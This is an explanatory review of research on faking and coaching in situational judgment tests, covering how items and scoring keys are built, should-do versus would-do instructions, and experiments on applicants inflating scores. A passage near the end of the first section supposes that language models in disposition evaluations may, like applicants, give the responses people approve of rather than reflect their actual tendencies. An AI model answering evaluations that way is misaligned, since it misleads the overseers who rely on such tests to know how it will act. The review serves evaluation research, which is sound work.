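# Faking and coaching on situational judgment tests, and what they predict about disposition evaluations of AI models

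## What is a situational judgment test, and how is it scored?

A situational judgment test (SJT) describes a difficult situation from work or study and lists several ways of responding to it. The applicant picks the best response, or ranks or rates all of them, and the score depends on how well those answers match a key set in advance. Employers have used SJTs since the mid-twentieth century, and medical schools adopted them more recently. SJTs differ from arithmetic or vocabulary tests, where the right answer follows from the rules of the subject, and from personality questionnaires, where people rate how well general statements describe them.

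Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study work and how workers are selected, have worried since the 1990s that applicants may recognize which response earns credit on the test even if they would not act that way.

### One item and its score

Peeters and Lievens (2005), in *Situational judgment tests and their predictiveness of college students' success*, print an item from a test that they gave to psychology students in Belgium. A student has so many assignments and so much to study that catching up looks impossible, and feels overwhelmed. What would you do? In paraphrase, the options are these:

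- (a) set priorities, list the steps for each task and work through them in order;
- (b) settle on what is realistic, finish that and leave the rest undone;
- (c) explain the problem to the professors and ask for later deadlines;
- (d) spend a day with friends, then go back to working hard.

A panel had already picked the best and worst option for every item. Choosing the panel's best option earns +1, choosing its worst earns −1, and choosing either of the other two earns 0. The best answer here is (a). Peeters and Lievens do not print the worst, but suppose it was (d). The student who plans then gains a point, the student who goes out with friends loses one, and the students who trim the workload or ask for extensions get 0. The test had 23 items, so totals could range from −23 to +23. Students told to answer honestly averaged 11.30.

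Other tests use other scoring rules, and the rule determines the penalty for a near miss. In *Developing a Situational Judgement Test to Assess Clinical Judgement*, Rei, Dupper and colleagues (2024) wrote 30 scenarios for fourth-year medical students, each with five responses that experts had ranked from most to least appropriate. They scored the same answers in five ways: by the experts' rank order, as right or wrong, as right or wrong with a negative correction, by distance from the best answer, and by the square of that distance. Right-or-wrong scoring gives the second-best response no more credit than the worst, while squared-distance scoring gives the second-best a penalty of 1 and the worst a penalty of 16.

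### Where the situations and the key come from

Test developers usually start from critical incidents, episodes in which someone on the job behaved notably well or badly. Oostrom, De Soete and Lievens (2015), in *Situational judgment testing*, describe the usual interview, in which the developer asks what led up to the incident, what the person did and what came of it. The lead-up becomes the situation in the test, and the behavior becomes one of the options. Next, people who know the job well say how they would handle each situation, or what they think is the best way to handle it. The developer sorts their answers by quality and typically keeps four. A separate group of experts then judges the options, and their judgments become the scoring key.

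Developing a situational judgment test can take a lot of work. *The use of Situational Judgment Tests in Admission to Higher Education* (Buyse, 2011) describes how the test was made for the entrance examination for medical and dental school in Flanders. The developers searched the literature and questioned experienced physicians and professors of general medicine until they had 376 usable examples of behavior. From these they wrote scripts for two films, one of a consultation with a patient and one of a discussion in a medical team. Two professors who taught consulting skills checked the scripts for realism, semi-professional actors played the parts, and a physician watched on the set. Each film came with 30 multiple-choice questions. *Situational judgment test as an additional tool in a medical admission test* reports that the Medical University of Graz developed its test from critical situations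 that students described having experienced as patients, relatives or students.

Writing the scoring key is harder than writing the situations, because for many items nobody can look up the answer. The National Research Council's *Situations and Situational Judgment Tests* (2015) reproduces a military example in which a squad on a field exercise is too tired to put up its tent, though it may rain. The squad leader has four options, and sensible people could defend more than one of them: promise light duty to the first four volunteers, let everyone sleep without tents, announce that they will all put up the tent together, or express sympathy but insist that the tent go up.

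Most developers base the scoring key on expert judgment, but who counts as an expert varies. Peeters and Lievens used ten first-year graduate students, with an average age of 23, who qualified by having successfully finished their undergraduate studies. The students marked the options they considered most and least effective, and discussed any item on which fewer than 80 percent agreed. The key therefore contains what successful students recommend, which may differ from what they did when they were overwhelmed themselves. *Surgical Professionalism* describes a test for surgical residents in Indonesia, for which a panel of ten ranked the options independently and then went through two rounds of consensus with a threshold of 70 percent. The developers dropped 23 scenarios because of inconsistent ratings, overlapping content or lack of consensus, and kept 26. Dropping such scenarios makes a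 key easier to defend, but the items that remain may be the ones whose answers an outsider could guess most easily.

Another limit of an expert key, as Oostrom and colleagues point out, is that the score measures agreement with one particular panel, and another panel might well produce a different key. The main alternative is to derive the key from data. Developers give the test to a large pilot group, find which answers correlate with the outcome they care about, and give credit for those answers. One such key was used to predict which insurance agents would quit. A data-based key reflects every flaw in the outcome measure as well as chance patterns in the pilot group, and it doesn't show why an answer is good. Developers can also derive the key from a theory, such as a model of how much of a decision a leader should hand to the team, but the key is then only as good as the theory. Expert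 and data-based keys have predicted performance about equally well, while results for theory-based keys are inconsistent.

The term "situational judgment test" describes a method of testing, and the situations can be about anything, so the term doesn't tell anyone which trait a given test measures. The honest students' scores in Belgium correlated .48 with conscientiousness on a personality questionnaire and only .06 with a test of reasoning. (Correlations run from −1 to +1, and 0 means no relationship.) Scores on other SJTs depend much more on reasoning ability. De Leng, Stegers‐Jager and colleagues (2018), in *Integrity situational judgement test for medical school selection*, say that medical schools use these tests widely although exactly what they measure remains unclear.

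### From 1926 to 1990

Questions of this sort are older than the situational judgment test. Whetzel and McDaniel (2009), in *Situational judgment tests*, describe an 1873 civil service examination in which would-be trademark examiners had to say what they would do with a bank's request to protect a device on its notes. Binet's 1905 intelligence scale included a question about what to do when someone who has offended you comes to apologize and, like the 1873 examination, did not give the test-taker a list of responses.

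The first widely used test that did was probably the George Washington Social Intelligence Test of 1926. One of its parts, Judgment in Social Situations, offered several solutions to each problem and counted only one as correct. The test became popular, and Scientific American's *Are You Socially Intelligent?* analyzed the scores of 7,000 people. Thorndike and Stein reviewed the evidence in 1937 and objected that the scores correlated very weakly with other measures of social attributes. In *History, Her Story*, the psychologist Frank Landy calls the test "ill-conceived" and writes that most serious specialists in mental measurement had dismissed it by 1960, though testers were still using it.

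American army psychologists used the format in the Second World War, writing scenarios to assess soldiers' judgment. Tests of supervisory potential, including the Practical Judgment Test of 1942, appeared from the 1940s, and some large companies added SJTs to the test batteries they used to identify future managers. But Buyse describes widespread use as practically nonexistent until 1990, when Motowidlo, Dunnette and Carter published a study of tests for selecting entry-level managers. In samples of managers from seven companies, test scores correlated with measures of job performance, with correlations from the .20s to the .40s.

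Motowidlo and colleagues called the SJT a low-fidelity simulation because the applicant chooses a response to a job situation but never has to carry it out. They reasoned that if people behave consistently, a sample of their behavior now should help predict their behavior later. This assumes that a choice on paper counts as a sample of behavior. Hanson, Horgen and Borman, in *Situational Judgment*, suggest instead that these tests measure job-relevant knowledge, especially of how to deal with people, and that they predict performance because such knowledge helps people do the work. The difference between these explanations often doesn't matter to an employer, but it does when an applicant knows what to do and doesn't do it.

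### Terms for the research that follows

Faking means deliberately changing one's answers to get a better score. If (d) is the worst option in the item about the overwhelmed student, someone who would go out with friends but marks the careful plan raises their score from −1 to +1. Experiments have shown that people can do this across a whole test. Some tests ask what one would do, and others ask what one should do. Coaching is preparation meant to raise a score, whether or not it improves what the test is meant to measure. Buyse cites a study by Cullen, Sackett and Lievens in which coaching on an SJT had an effect of d = .24.

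That d is the standardized difference, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The honest students in Belgium had a standard deviation of 4.27 points, so a group that averaged one point more than they did would differ from them by a d of about .23. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher group outscores about 84 percent of the lower group at d = 1 and about 59 percent at d = .24.

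Criterion-related validity is the correlation between test scores and a separate measure of the outcome that matters (the criterion), such as job performance. For the honest students, the test correlated .33 with grades. This correlation is only partly a prediction, because the students were in their second year and the grades included those from their first. Many studies of employees also fall short of prediction, because they test people who already hold the job and compare the scores with ratings of their current work.

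Incremental validity is how much a test adds to prediction beyond the measures already in use. Whetzel and McDaniel give an example from a 2007 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. Cognitive ability alone correlated .25 with job performance, and the best weighted combination of cognitive ability and an SJT correlated .28, so the SJT added .03. This gain is small, but an employer who screens thousands of applicants may still find it worthwhile.

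### Why employers and medical schools use these tests

SJTs predict performance moderately well by the standards of the field. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate their validity at .26, compared with .42 for structured interviews, .19 for unstructured interviews and .07 for years of experience. Their 2022 estimate for general cognitive ability was .31, which newer data lowered to .23.

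Most of the evidence on SJTs comes from people who, unlike job applicants, probably had little reason to fake their answers. Buyse notes that 114 of the 118 studies in the 2007 meta-analysis tested people at roughly the time their performance was measured, typically employees already in the job. Researchers commonly tell such employees that the results will not affect their careers.

Employers also want tests with smaller score differences between racial groups. Sackett and colleagues report a gap between Black and White test-takers of d = .79 on tests of general cognitive ability, compared with .34 to .39 on SJTs. SJT questions also resemble the job, which applicants and managers like. Hanson and colleagues note that in 1961 one psychologist thought this resemblance might justify using an SJT even if it didn't improve prediction. SJTs also cost less than assessment centers because large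 groups can take them at once, whereas assessment center candidates have to act out their responses.

Medical schools use situational judgment tests because grades and science examinations reveal little about how a future doctor will treat people. Schools want evidence of integrity, empathy and teamwork, the qualities listed in *Lessons learned from 15 years of non‐grades‐based selection for medical school*. Flanders considered interviews when it designed its examination but rejected them, mostly because it expected too many applicants. More than 30,000 candidates sat the examination between 1997 and 2011, and it alone decided who could start medicine or dentistry. Some schools have tried to get closer to real behavior by removing the list of options. *Measuring personal characteristics in applicants to German medical schools* (Knorr, Mielke and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot of Casper,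 a Canadian test, with 12 scenarios and three open-ended questions after each.

AI researchers have adopted the format too. A disposition evaluation is meant to show how a model tends to act rather than what it can do, and many of these evaluations describe a situation to a language model and score its choice against a key. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, gave 25 models scenarios in which someone needs advice. They had another model sort each free-form answer into one of two opposed actions, then compared the results with the preferences of ten people for each of 2,262 scenarios. Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, also use SJTs to look for stable behavioral tendencies in models. Both studies score responses to described situations, and a model, like an applicant, may have learned which responses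 people approve of.

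## What changes when a test asks "what should you do" instead of "what would you do"?

In a sample item from Whetzel and McDaniel, you might miss a project deadline that matters a great deal to your supervisor, and nobody is free to help. The nine responses include looking for other ways to finish in time, working as many hours as it takes, warning the supervisor, handing in whatever is ready on the due date, and quitting. A test developer can ask either which response is best or which one you would most likely choose, without changing the rest of the item.

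Asking people what they should do is called a knowledge instruction, and asking what they would do is called a behavioral-tendency instruction. Both can use the same scoring key. For example, the Belgian psychology students had to say what they would do, but they earned points for choosing what a panel thought best.

Both instructions come in several forms, depending on how many of the responses the applicant has to judge:

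| The applicant judges | Knowledge instruction | Behavioral-tendency instruction |
|---|---|---|
| one response | What is the best answer? | What are you most likely to do? |
| two responses | Pick the best and the worst. | Pick the ones you would be most and least likely to choose. |
| every response | Rate how effective each one is. | Rate how likely you would be to do each one. |

"What should you do?" is also a knowledge instruction. Oostrom and colleagues note that psychologists call the two types "should-do" and "would-do" instructions.

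### Typical and maximal performance

Oostrom and colleagues relate the two instructions to a distinction used by the psychologist Lee Cronbach between maximal performance, the best someone can do when trying, and typical performance, what they usually do. An applicant taking a typing test knows they are being timed and types as fast as they can, so the result measures maximal performance. Counting the pages they type in an ordinary week would measure typical performance. Tests of reasoning and job knowledge are meant to measure maximal performance, while personality questionnaires are meant to measure typical performance.

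A situational judgment test (SJT) can ask candidates what they should do or what they would do. Lievens, Peeters and Schollaert (2008) explain in *Situational judgment tests: A review of recent research* that under a knowledge instruction, candidates try to show that they know the most effective answer, much as they would on a job knowledge test. Under a behavioral-tendency instruction, they report how they typically behave, as they would on a personality questionnaire. Nobody checks these reports against actual behavior, and applicants may be wrong about their habits or lie about them.

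Asking what applicants should do tests their knowledge, which leaves much less room for lying. Suppose the scoring key gives credit for looking for other ways to finish in time. Two applicants, Ana and Ben, both know that this is the best response, but only Ana would actually do it, while Ben would hand in whatever was ready. If the test asks what they would do, Ana earns the credit by answering honestly, and Ben can earn it only by lying. Both can truthfully mark the credited response if the test asks which one is best. Applicants who don't know which response is best can guess, but they can't fake knowing it, just as they couldn't fake a high score on an arithmetic test.

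But the knowledge question no longer separates Ana from Ben, and the employer may have wanted to know which of them would finish the project. The question also protects only partly against faking, because the credited response is usually the one a panel picked. Someone who privately thinks warning the supervisor is a mistake, but suspects the panel liked it, can still mark it as best.

In *Literature Summary*, a report for the US Air Force, Sullivan, Whetzel and McCloy (2019) claim only that faking is "less of an issue" with should-do questions. They add that applicants who know nothing about a situation might still answer from their personality. They also write that many organizations avoid would-do tests wherever people have a motive to fake. HumRRO, the research organization that employed all three, recommends should-do questions for high-stakes testing and would-do questions for measuring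 qualities that resemble personality traits.

### The 2007 meta-analysis

If knowledge questions call for maximal performance, scores on them should depend more on reasoning ability and less on personality than scores on behavioral-tendency questions do. McDaniel, Hartman, Whetzel and Grubb tested this in *Situational judgment tests, response instructions, and validity* (2007), a meta-analysis that sorted earlier studies by which type of question the test asked. The table gives the average correlation of SJT scores with each of five other measures, corrected for measurement error.

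| SJT scores correlated with | Knowledge instruction | Behavioral-tendency instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | .35 | .19 |
| Agreeableness | .19 | .37 |
| Conscientiousness | .24 | .34 |
| Emotional stability | .12 | .35 |
| Job performance | .26 | .26 |

The first four rows fit the prediction. The figures for cognitive ability come from 24,656 people who took tests with knowledge instructions and 6,203 who took tests with behavioral-tendency instructions, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the pattern doesn't extend to every personality trait. Extraversion and openness to experience correlated more strongly with scores under knowledge instructions (.15 and .14) than under behavioral-tendency instructions (.08 and .11).

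All of these correlations are modest. Even the highest, .37, means that agreeableness is associated with only about 14 percent of the variation in scores. Changing the instruction therefore changes how much scores reflect reasoning and how much they reflect personality, but most of the variation reflects neither.

The last row, where the two kinds of test predict job performance equally well, is harder to explain. A plausible reason is that reasoning and personality both help people do their jobs, so a test can draw less on one and more on the other without predicting performance any worse. An employer who wants to measure conscientiousness rather than predict job performance would find that would-do scores track a conscientiousness questionnaire more closely than should-do scores, at least when people answer honestly.

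The choice of instruction makes little difference to employers who already use other tests. Whetzel and McDaniel report that adding an SJT to a cognitive ability test raised the correlation with job performance by .05 with behavioral-tendency instructions and by .03 with knowledge instructions. When the SJT was added to a personality questionnaire, the gains were .06 and .07, respectively. They doubt that differences of this size matter in practice.

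The effect on group differences may matter more. In a separate meta-analysis that Whetzel and McDaniel summarize, SJTs that correlated more strongly with cognitive ability tended to have larger score gaps between White and Black test-takers (r = .77 across 30 comparisons). Knowledge instructions make a test harder to fake, but they also tie scores more closely to cognitive ability, so they may bring back part of the group gap that many employers adopted SJTs to reduce.

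### The same items under both instructions

The main meta-analysis compares different tests, so the situations in those tests, rather than the instruction, might account for the different correlations. Developers who plan to ask what one should do may write different situations from developers who plan to ask what one would do.

McDaniel and colleagues therefore ran a smaller analysis of studies in which people answered the same items under both instructions. Cognitive ability correlated .28 with scores under knowledge instructions and .17 under behavioral-tendency instructions. Correlations with personality were again higher under behavioral-tendency instructions, rising from .21 to .33 for conscientiousness, from .14 to .20 for agreeableness and from .02 to .13 for emotional stability. The instruction itself evidently has an effect. But the gaps for agreeableness and emotional stability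 are clearly smaller than in the main analysis, so differences between the tests may have contributed to the larger gaps there.

In one experiment with this design, Nguyen, Biderman and McDaniel, in *Effects of Response Instructions on Faking a Situational Judgment Test* (2005), gave 203 students 31 work situations with five responses each. For every situation the students marked the best and worst responses, and then the ones they would be most and least likely to choose. When they answered honestly, their knowledge scores correlated .56 with a test of cognitive ability, and their behavioral-tendency scores correlated .38. (When they faked, their behavioral-tendency scores rose, while the results for knowledge scores were inconsistent.)

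The 99 students who answered honestly before they had to fake averaged 20.72 on the knowledge question and 14.38 on the behavioral-tendency question, a gap of about d = 1.1. Their answers matched the key much less often when they said what they would do than when they said what was best. The two scores also ranked the students differently, with a correlation of only .43 across both groups. The students could see both questions as they read each situation, which may have made them more willing to admit the difference or pushed them to answer more consistently.

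For job performance, the same-item analysis gave a different result from the main one. With content held constant, scores correlated .26 with job performance under knowledge instructions and .12 under behavioral-tendency instructions. The difference favors knowledge instructions, but it rests on three samples totaling 290 people, and in a group that small chance can easily move a correlation by .11 in either direction. McDaniel and colleagues put more trust in the larger dataset, where the instruction made no difference.

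Preferring the larger dataset is reasonable only if the two kinds of test had similar content. Otherwise, the smaller analysis has the better design. To check whether the content was similar, McDaniel and colleagues showed 23 experts the items without the instructions and asked which instruction each item came with. The experts were right 57.1 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing. They should have done better if developers had written noticeably different situations for the two kinds of test. The items could still differ in ways that experts don't notice, but the check makes the main comparison more credible.

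Later summaries don't always distinguish between the two analyses. Sullivan and colleagues write that the 2007 meta-analysis found higher validity for should-do instructions. That is true of the analysis with 290 people, but McDaniel and colleagues didn't draw that conclusion. Whetzel was an author of both publications.

### An experiment that favored "would do"

Ployhart and Ehrhart had already come to a different conclusion in *Be Careful What You Ask for* (2003). They wrote six versions of one SJT that differed only in the instructions. In the first phase, 486 people each took one version. Several weeks later, 231 people, 146 of them from the first phase, took all six. They compared the scores with several criteria, including self-ratings and peer ratings.

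Asking what people should do instead of what they would do had a large effect on their answers, the reliability of the scores and how well the scores predicted the criteria. Would-do wording generally did better and had substantially higher criterion-related validity. Even with identical items, scores from the two versions correlated only weakly. An employer could therefore rank the same applicants quite differently by changing one line of instructions.

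The result on validity is less certain. If the six groups in the first phase were about equal, each had around 81 people, and a correlation from a group that small could easily be off by .2. The criteria may also have raised the correlations for the would-do versions. People who describe themselves generously on a test will probably also rate their own performance generously, so test scores and self-ratings can agree even if neither is accurate. Peer ratings are less affected by this problem.

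Would-do versions also gave more stable scores when people took the test a second time, but Oostrom and colleagues point out that these comparisons involved only 21 to 30 people each.

The number of responses people had to judge also mattered. Internal consistency measures how far the items in a test agree about who scores high and who scores low. Lievens, Peeters and Schollaert report that it was .73 when people rated the effectiveness of every response, .60 when they picked the best and worst, and .24 when they picked only the most effective one. All three versions used knowledge instructions. A study that compared a should-do test with ratings to a would-do test with a single choice would therefore mix the effect of the instructions with the effect of the number of responses judged.

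Low internal consistency doesn't necessarily make an SJT a bad test. Whetzel and McDaniel advise against using this measure for most SJTs, because a single item can draw on several abilities and traits. An applicant might recommend updating the supervisor about the deadline out of intelligence, conscientiousness or both. Scores on items that draw on different qualities needn't correlate.

On identical items, Ployhart and Ehrhart found better prediction with would-do wording than with should-do wording, but the three samples in the 2007 meta-analysis showed the reverse. Both results come from small groups, and neither is a strong reason to doubt the larger comparison, in which the instruction made no difference.

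### Employees with little reason to fake

A more serious limitation is that all but four of the 118 validity studies in that larger comparison were concurrent, so they mostly tested current employees, who had little reason to fake.

This matters more for would-do questions than for knowledge questions. If Ben already works for the company and his answers have no consequences, he has little reason to hide that he would hand in unfinished work. The would-do question can then separate him from Ana, and the .26 for behavioral-tendency instructions reflects answers given under these conditions. If Ben were applying for the job, he would have a reason to lie. If enough applicants lie, the validity of would-do scores may fall because the scores will carry less information about how people behave. Knowledge scores should change less, because both employees and applicants can get their best possible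 score by answering truthfully.

The same doubt applies to the correlations with personality. The would-do scores of employees who answer candidly may follow their actual conscientiousness. If applicants all claim to be conscientious, their scores may instead reflect how well they can tell what the employer wants. Whetzel and McDaniel call for studies of real applicants on both points.

In *The effects of response instructions on situational judgment test performance and validity*, Lievens, Sackett and Buyse (2009) compared the two instructions in real selection. They randomly assigned 2,184 medical school candidates to say either what they would do or what they should do, and found no meaningful difference in average scores and no difference in validity. Sullivan and colleagues think this is probably because applicants treat a would-do question as a should-do question when a place is at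 stake.

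## How far do people raise their scores when they try, and when a place depends on it?

Sullivan and colleagues' explanation of the medical school result holds only if applicants can tell which responses would score higher than their honest ones and are willing to give them. Researchers usually study the ability by telling volunteers to fake. Those studies can't show what applicants choose to do, so researchers study willingness by comparing people who have something to gain from a high score with people who don't.

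### Faking on request

Peeters and Lievens gave their Belgian psychology students a reasoning test and a personality questionnaire under ordinary instructions, then split them at random for the SJT. They asked 138 students to be as honest as possible and choose the response that best described what they would do. They told the other 153 to choose the response that would make the best impression, as if they were taking a college admission exam and wanted the highest score.

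The honest students averaged 11.30 out of 23, and the fakers averaged 15.05. Peeters and Lievens report this gap as d = .89, which means the average faker outscored about 81 percent of the honest students. Pooling the two groups' standard deviations, a common alternative, gives about .98. Women gained somewhat more from faking than men (d = .94 against .76).

Faking would have a larger effect at a college that admits only the best scorers. Peeters and Lievens found that fakers made up 53 percent of the whole sample but 76 percent of the top quarter, the students with 16 points or more. A student who faked was therefore nearly three times as likely to score that high as one who answered honestly. In the bottom quarter, 69 percent had answered honestly.

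Still, the fakers scored almost 8 points below the maximum. They were trying to please the panel and had no reason to hold back, so they must often have misjudged what the panel wanted. Faking a test like this takes some knowledge of the scoring key, which these students only partly had.

Faking also changed what the scores were related to:

| SJT scores correlated with | Honest students | Fakers |
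|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .48 | .18 |
| Openness to experience | .28 | −.03 |
| Agreeableness | .26 | .04 |
| Reasoning | .06 | −.05 |
| Grades | .33 | .09 |

Both groups filled in the personality questionnaire under the same instructions, so the drop in the first three rows must come from the SJT. The fakers' scores were also less spread out, which tends to weaken correlations, but correcting for this only raised the correlation with grades from .09 to .11. The SJT explained 5.1 percent of the variation in grades beyond what reasoning and personality explained among the honest students, but 0.3 percent among the fakers.

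The row for reasoning is more surprising, because it shows no relationship between the fakers' scores and their results on the reasoning test. Students with better reasoning might have been expected to fake better, since they had to work out what a panel wants. But the test consisted of abstract puzzles, which may have little to do with guessing what other people approve of. All the students had also reached the second year of university, and a narrow range of ability in a group can hide a real relationship.

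The instruction to fake was close to a knowledge question, because choosing the response that makes the best impression is much like choosing the best response, except that the student thinks about the judge rather than the problem. In the American experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, students answering honestly scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher when they said what was best than when they said what they would do. The Belgian fakers' rise of .89 is therefore roughly what one would expect if they had simply reported what they thought was right instead of what they usually do.

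### The same people, honest and faking

The Belgian experiment compared different students. Nguyen and colleagues instead had each of their 203 students take the same test twice, once honestly and once while playing the part of a job applicant. The job was customer service representative, such as a bank teller, and the students had to answer in the way that would best guarantee getting it. One group answered honestly first and the other faked first, with these average scores on the two questions:

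| Group | Question | Honest | Faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest first (99 students) | Knowledge | 20.72 | 18.87 |
| | Behavioral tendency | 14.38 | 16.67 |
| Faking first (104 students) | Knowledge | 18.50 | 20.96 |
| | Behavioral tendency | 13.03 | 14.06 |

Behavioral-tendency scores were higher under faking in both groups, by d = .34 for students who answered honestly first and .15 for those who faked first. Both figures are well below the Belgian .89, but the two studies used different tests and tasks. The Belgian students had to get the highest score, while the American students had to imagine what someone hiring a bank teller would like to hear.

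Students got higher knowledge scores on their first attempt, whether they faked first or answered honestly first. Those who answered honestly first did worse when they faked (d = −.34), and those who faked first did better when they faked (d = .45).

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that students did their best the first time, whether they were asked to answer honestly or to fake. A student answering honestly marks the response they consider best, and so does a student faking to get a job. When the experimenter then asks for something different, the student changes some answers, mostly for the worse. If they are right, knowledge scores are relatively immune to faking.

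Nguyen and colleagues call this interpretation tentative because they didn't ask the students how they had changed their answers. But it fits the results better than fatigue, the obvious alternative in a session that lasted about an hour and a half and contained the same situations twice. Fatigue should have lowered second attempts at the would-do question too. That would have made the faking effect smaller for students who faked second, but it was larger for them.

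The evidence for faking on the would-do question is also weaker than it looks. On first attempts, the students who answered honestly averaged 14.38 and those who faked averaged 14.06, so faking appears to have gained them nothing. But the group that answered honestly first had scored about two points higher (roughly .3 standard deviations) on a test of cognitive ability, which may have hidden a small effect. Having taken the test once may also make people better at faking it, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest.

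The students raised their personality scores more than their SJT scores. Averaged over the two orders, faking added .24 to would-do scores on the SJT, .58 to conscientiousness and .75 to emotional stability (1.00 among those who had been honest first). The desirable answer is obvious when a questionnaire asks whether you stay calm under pressure, while an SJT may offer several reasonable-sounding responses. Students who raised one score a lot also tended to raise the others (the median correlation between gains was .33), so some people may be better at faking in general, or more willing to do it.

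Nguyen and colleagues point out that faking would do little harm if everyone did it equally well, because it would add the same amount to every score and leave the ranking unchanged. But they cite McFarland and Ryan's finding that people who score high on conscientiousness and emotional stability fake less. An employer looking for conscientious people would then rank some of them lower because they answered honestly.

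A later experiment makes knowledge questions look less safe. *Faking on a situational judgment test in a medical school selection setting* (De Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2019) summarizes a 2017 study by Oostrom, Köbis, Ronay and Cremers in which faking raised would-do scores by .92 and should-do (knowledge) scores by .71. Order mattered here too, as the should-do effect was only .11 for people who answered honestly first but 1.31 for people who faked first. Averaging over the two orders largely cancels out the advantage of the first attempt, and it leaves a large effect on the knowledge question in this study (.71) but almost none in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (.07).

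The knowledge question therefore doesn't always protect a test from faking, perhaps because people who fake mark the answer they expect the panel to prefer rather than the one they think is best.

### Why the early studies disagreed

The earliest results conflicted. In a study that Haas and McDaniel presented in 1999, people raised their scores by half a standard deviation when they faked. Juraska and Drasgow randomly assigned people to answer honestly or to fake, and reported in 2001 that the two groups scored almost the same on a multimedia test of conflict resolution. The groups' scores did differ on a paper personality questionnaire, so people had evidently followed the instruction to fake.

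Vasilopoulos, Reilly and Leaman concluded in 2000 that an SJT could be faked. The wording of the question can't explain their disagreement with Juraska and Drasgow, because both tests asked people what they would most likely do. But the two studies measured different things. Vasilopoulos and colleagues told nobody to fake. They compared real applicants who scored high on a measure of impression management, the habit of presenting oneself favorably, with those who scored low. Applicants high in impression management did better on the SJT, by .18 if they knew little about the job, .22 if they knew it moderately well and .73 if they knew it well.

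The last figure suggests that wanting to impress helps mainly when applicants know what the job rewards. Someone who has never worked behind a counter may not know whether a bank wants its tellers to settle a complaint themselves or call the manager. This would also explain why the Belgian students could raise their scores so much, since the test was about student life and they had been students for more than a year.

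However, impression management scales may be a poor measure of faking. Peeters and Lievens cite researchers who argue that these scales partly measure real differences in personality. An unusually considerate applicant may score high on such a scale, and also do better on an SJT, without faking.

### When the answers count

Applicants who can fake don't necessarily do so. Peeters and Lievens make this point about their own experiment, which they call a worst case, and cite a meta-analysis by Edens and Arthur (2000). In that meta-analysis, people told to fake in the laboratory raised their scores by .73, while people with a real motive to look good scored .30 higher than people without one. In the studies that compared job applicants with current employees, the gap was .17.

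These figures come from research on faking in general, mostly on personality questionnaires and similar measures, since hardly anyone had studied faking on SJTs by then. They are also averages, so a small figure can hide large increases by some applicants. If a fifth of applicants raised their scores by .85 and the rest answered honestly, the average would rise by only .17, yet the fakers could still take a large share of the places.

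Other work on personality tests has found similar but more mixed results. *Fake It to Make It* (George, 2020) cites a 2019 review by Cao and Drasgow in which instructions to fake raised scores by more than the difference between applicants and employees. But it also cites a 1998 study by Rosse and colleagues that found about as much faking among real applicants as in experiments. *Testing personality in student selection* cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies that measured the same people at both high and low stakes. Applicants scored moderately higher when the stakes were high. This design is better because differences between applicants and employees can't produce the result.

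Such differences are a particular problem with SJTs. Employees have experience of the job, and the employer has already selected them, so they may know the better responses without faking. This can hide faking by applicants or even lead employees to score higher. Ployhart and colleagues found in 2003 that applicants outscored employees by .88 on a paper test and by .59 on a web version. In 2004, Weekley and colleagues found that applicants scored .60 lower than employees, but this does not prove that the applicants were honest.

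De Leng and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the same 317 applicants to a Dutch medical school twice. The applicants rated responses to ten scenarios about integrity at a voluntary orientation day, and again three months later on the day of the selection tests. With two scoring methods, scores rose by .25 and .28. With a third, they fell by .23, because that method penalizes extreme ratings and the applicants gave more of them on the selection day.

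The rise is small, and practice might account for nearly all of it. On the selection day, applicants who had already seen the test did better than 274 who hadn't, by .27 under both of the methods that showed a rise. However, the people who chose to attend the orientation day may already have been keener or better prepared.

The applicants also had less reason to fake than the setting suggests. De Leng and colleagues told them on both occasions that the SJT wouldn't affect the decision, and the test used should-do instructions, which generally leave less to gain from faking. The study shows that the same people answered somewhat differently when they took the SJT alongside tests that counted, but not how they would have answered a would-do test that decided whether they got in.

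### Do candidates answer "would" as "should"?

The 2009 study by Lievens and colleagues came closer to that situation. It randomly assigned medical school candidates to one question or the other, and which question they got made no meaningful difference to their average score. In the American experiment, changing the question had moved honest answers by more than a standard deviation.

The natural inference is that candidates who were asked what they would do answered with what they thought they should do. But people who want to become doctors may really behave as they think they should, and then honest answers to the two questions would also agree. The study can't rule this out by itself, because none of its candidates answered when the stakes were low.

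Zhang, Cullen and Sackett (2021), in *Effects of response instructions on situational judgment test performance*, compared questions about what people would do with questions about what they should do. They used both kinds with 946 medical residents, who took the test for their own development, and with 275 applicants to residency programs, who took it as part of selection. Applicants scored higher than residents, and scores were higher on should-do questions than on would-do questions. The gap between the two kinds of question was larger among the residents.

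People in medicine don't always say they would do what they should. The residents, who had little to lose, admitted to a larger gap between the two than the applicants did, which counts against the idea that future doctors are simply unusually consistent. The applicants' higher scores also point towards faking, since the residents had more training and might have been expected to know the better responses.

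But nobody randomly assigned these people to be residents or applicants. Residents who had nothing at stake may have answered less carefully, which would lower their scores on both questions. A ceiling could also explain part of the narrower gap among applicants. If should-do scores are already close to the maximum, they can't rise much when the stakes go up, while would-do scores can. Faking is still the simpler explanation, because carelessness and a ceiling would have to combine in just the right way to produce the whole pattern.

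The switch seems to have been incomplete in the 2009 study. If every candidate in the would-do half had ignored the wording and answered the should-do question, both halves would have taken the same test, and because candidates were assigned at random, their results should have differed only by chance. Average scores and validity did match, but the correlation with cognitive ability was higher in the should-do half, as it is when little is at stake.

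At least some candidates, though not necessarily many, must therefore have answered the two questions differently. With about 1,090 people in each half, a difference between the two correlations could be statistically significant even if it was less than .1.

One explanation is that a minority of candidates told the truth. Some clever candidates, like Ben, know the right response but wouldn't choose it. If a few of them admitted this, the link between cognitive ability and would-do scores would weaken, but the average score might not fall noticeably. If honesty lowers a candidate's score by 1.1 standard deviations and one candidate in ten is honest, the average falls by only .11 standard deviations.

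Possibly, nearly everyone was also trying to impress, but the two questions made them think about different things. Candidates asked which response is best may think about what would work, while candidates asked what they would do may think about how the answer makes them look, and choose the response that sounds kindest or most responsible. Average scores could then be the same for both questions, even though different people would do well on each.

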